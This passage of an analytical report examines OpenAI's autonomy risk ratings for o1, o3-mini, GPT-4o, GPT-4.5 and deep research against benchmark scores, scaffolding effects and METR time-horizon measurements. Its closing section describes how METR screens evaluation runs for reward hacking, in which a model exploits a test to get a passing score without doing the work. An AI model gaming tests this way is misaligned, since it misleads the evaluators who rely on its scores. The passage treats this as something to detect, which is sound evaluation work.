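| SWE-bench Verified | 61% with tools, 39% with Agentless | o1: 48% with Agentless |
| Replication and resource tasks | no main task passed | o1-preview had the best overall score |
| MLE-bench, ten attempts | more than 10 points below o1-preview | o1-preview: 37% |
| Reproducing OpenAI's code changes | 0% | lowest of the models tested |

Apart from the interview questions, o3-mini beat the o1 models only on software repairs, and only with the internal tools. It did badly on the tests closest to real machine-learning research, which OpenAI gave as the reason it did not qualify for High.

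On a fair reading, o3-mini met the written definition through its second route. It clearly didn't meet the first, since it couldn't complete the main replication tasks at all. OpenAI's explanation repeats the second route's phrase "well-specified coding tasks", and repairing real open-source projects is harder than working in the toy or handcrafted repositories that the definition mentions. The definition sets no success rate for this route, so a 61% success rate doesn't disqualify o3-mini. OpenAI's internal tools may have been more than "basic scaffolding", but the framework called for strong elicitation elsewhere.

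With a better agent, o1 might also have qualified for Medium on its SWE-bench score. OpenAI called o3-mini the first model to reach Medium for autonomy in the same system card that listed o1 at 48%. If OpenAI applied a SWE-bench cut-off consistently, the cut-off must have been above 48% and no higher than o3-mini's 61%. With the Weights & Biases agent, o1 would probably have scored roughly 57–62% on a single run. That would probably have been enough if the cut-off was 50% or 55%, and o1 would have had about an even chance if it was 60%.

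The Weights & Biases agent took about two months of tuning and came out only in January, so a tester working with the near-final o1 in November might not have reached the same score. OpenAI had more people and knew how it had trained the model, but it is unclear when its internal tools were ready.

GPT-4o was further from a higher rating. Even after fine-tuning it reached only 44%, below the 48% that evidently wasn't enough for o1. Kwa and colleagues also used published SWE-bench results to calculate separate horizons of 6 minutes for GPT-4o and 51 minutes for o1, based on estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. Few of the bugs in the benchmark would take a programmer more than an hour, so o1 was already close to handling typical ones, while GPT-4o was not.

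If the second route is read literally, so that simple, well-specified jobs in a toy repository were enough, then o1 probably met the definition with the scores OpenAI already had, and GPT-4o might have as well. In that case, the Low ratings would have come from how OpenAI interpreted its definition, and changing them wouldn't have required a better scaffold. If OpenAI had the first route in mind, a better scaffold probably wouldn't have been enough to change them. A better scaffold could have changed the rating only if the threshold OpenAI used in practice was a coding score between what o1 got with Agentless and what it could get with tools.

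### Deep research and GPT-4.5

In February 2025, OpenAI rated deep research Medium and GPT-4.5 Low. Deep research also scored higher on the replication and resource tasks (about 78%, compared with about 40% for GPT-4.5). A threshold based on replication would explain those two ratings, but not o3-mini's.

GPT-4.5 is useful because METR measured its horizon. According to OpenAI (2025), METR had seven days of access to an earlier version of the model and ran quick tests in a scaffold optimised for o1. METR estimated a horizon of around 30 minutes, between GPT-4o's and o1's. OpenAI found GPT-4.5 weaker than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of its own risk tests.

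OpenAI rated GPT-4.5, which had a horizon of 30 minutes, Low even after it had begun giving other models Medium ratings. These measurements are noisy enough that 30 minutes is hard to tell apart from o1's 39, so GPT-4.5's rating weakly supports o1's. It also fits a coding threshold that GPT-4.5 failed to reach and o1 might have reached with tools, so it doesn't settle which standard OpenAI was using.

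Later ratings can't settle the question either, because OpenAI dropped the distinction between Low and Medium in April 2025. Under its revised framework, OpenAI still tracked AI self-improvement, which had been one part of model autonomy, but treated autonomous replication only as a research topic.

### What newer models added

METR's later measurements give a sense of how small scaffold gains are compared with the models' progress. The table gives estimates on METR's revised tasks.

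| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

All the figures except the last predate METR's March 2026 correction of a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a quarter. The correction makes little difference to the overall rise. The horizon doubled about seven times from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026.

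Almost all of that came with new models. METR also ran GPT-4o in its newer testing system, where it got 5 minutes, slightly less than the 6 minutes it got on the same revised tasks in the old system. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result also barely changed. A modern scaffold tuned specifically for GPT-4o might have done better, but two years of progress in general-purpose scaffolds did not visibly improve its result.

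Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that many of the recent gains probably came more from code interpreters, verification and harnesses than from larger models. This may be partly right, since developers now train models to work with such tools, and gains from that training are due partly to the models and partly to the tools. But METR found no significant difference between commercial and simple scaffolds for Opus 4.5 or GPT-5, so it seems unlikely that harnesses were the main cause of the rise in METR's own measurements.

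The estimates at the top of the table are much less certain than those at the bottom. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." *How to game the METR plot* had criticised the earlier task set because only 14 tasks covered the lengths that determined the leading models' horizons. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

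Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than on the benchmark, and that the gap is growing. If so, the benchmark overstates what o1 could do in practice, and o1 was more than 4.6 doublings short of the strict reading of Medium.

METR estimates that the leading model's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 and about every three months from 2024. A scaffold that doubled o1's horizon would therefore have given about the same gain as waiting three to seven months for a better model. That is a long time for a company deciding whether to release a model now, but the scaffold would not have made o1 comparable to the systems that arrived in 2026.

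### How METR checks elicitation now

METR's current procedure addresses several of the problems that made the 2024 results hard to interpret. METR still fixes spurious failures on separate practice tasks, and it also uses those tasks to choose a scaffold for each model, such as a simple ReAct loop, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex. It then gives the model six independent attempts at each task in the larger test set.

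After the runs, METR checks whether the model had a large enough token budget. It also looks for reward hacking, where a model gets a passing score by exploiting the test instead of doing the work. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR changes any scores. OpenAI's staff also read o1's passing runs in 2024, but OpenAI didn't publish any check of whether the failed runs had a large enough budget.

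The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, longer than the six days METR had with o1-preview.
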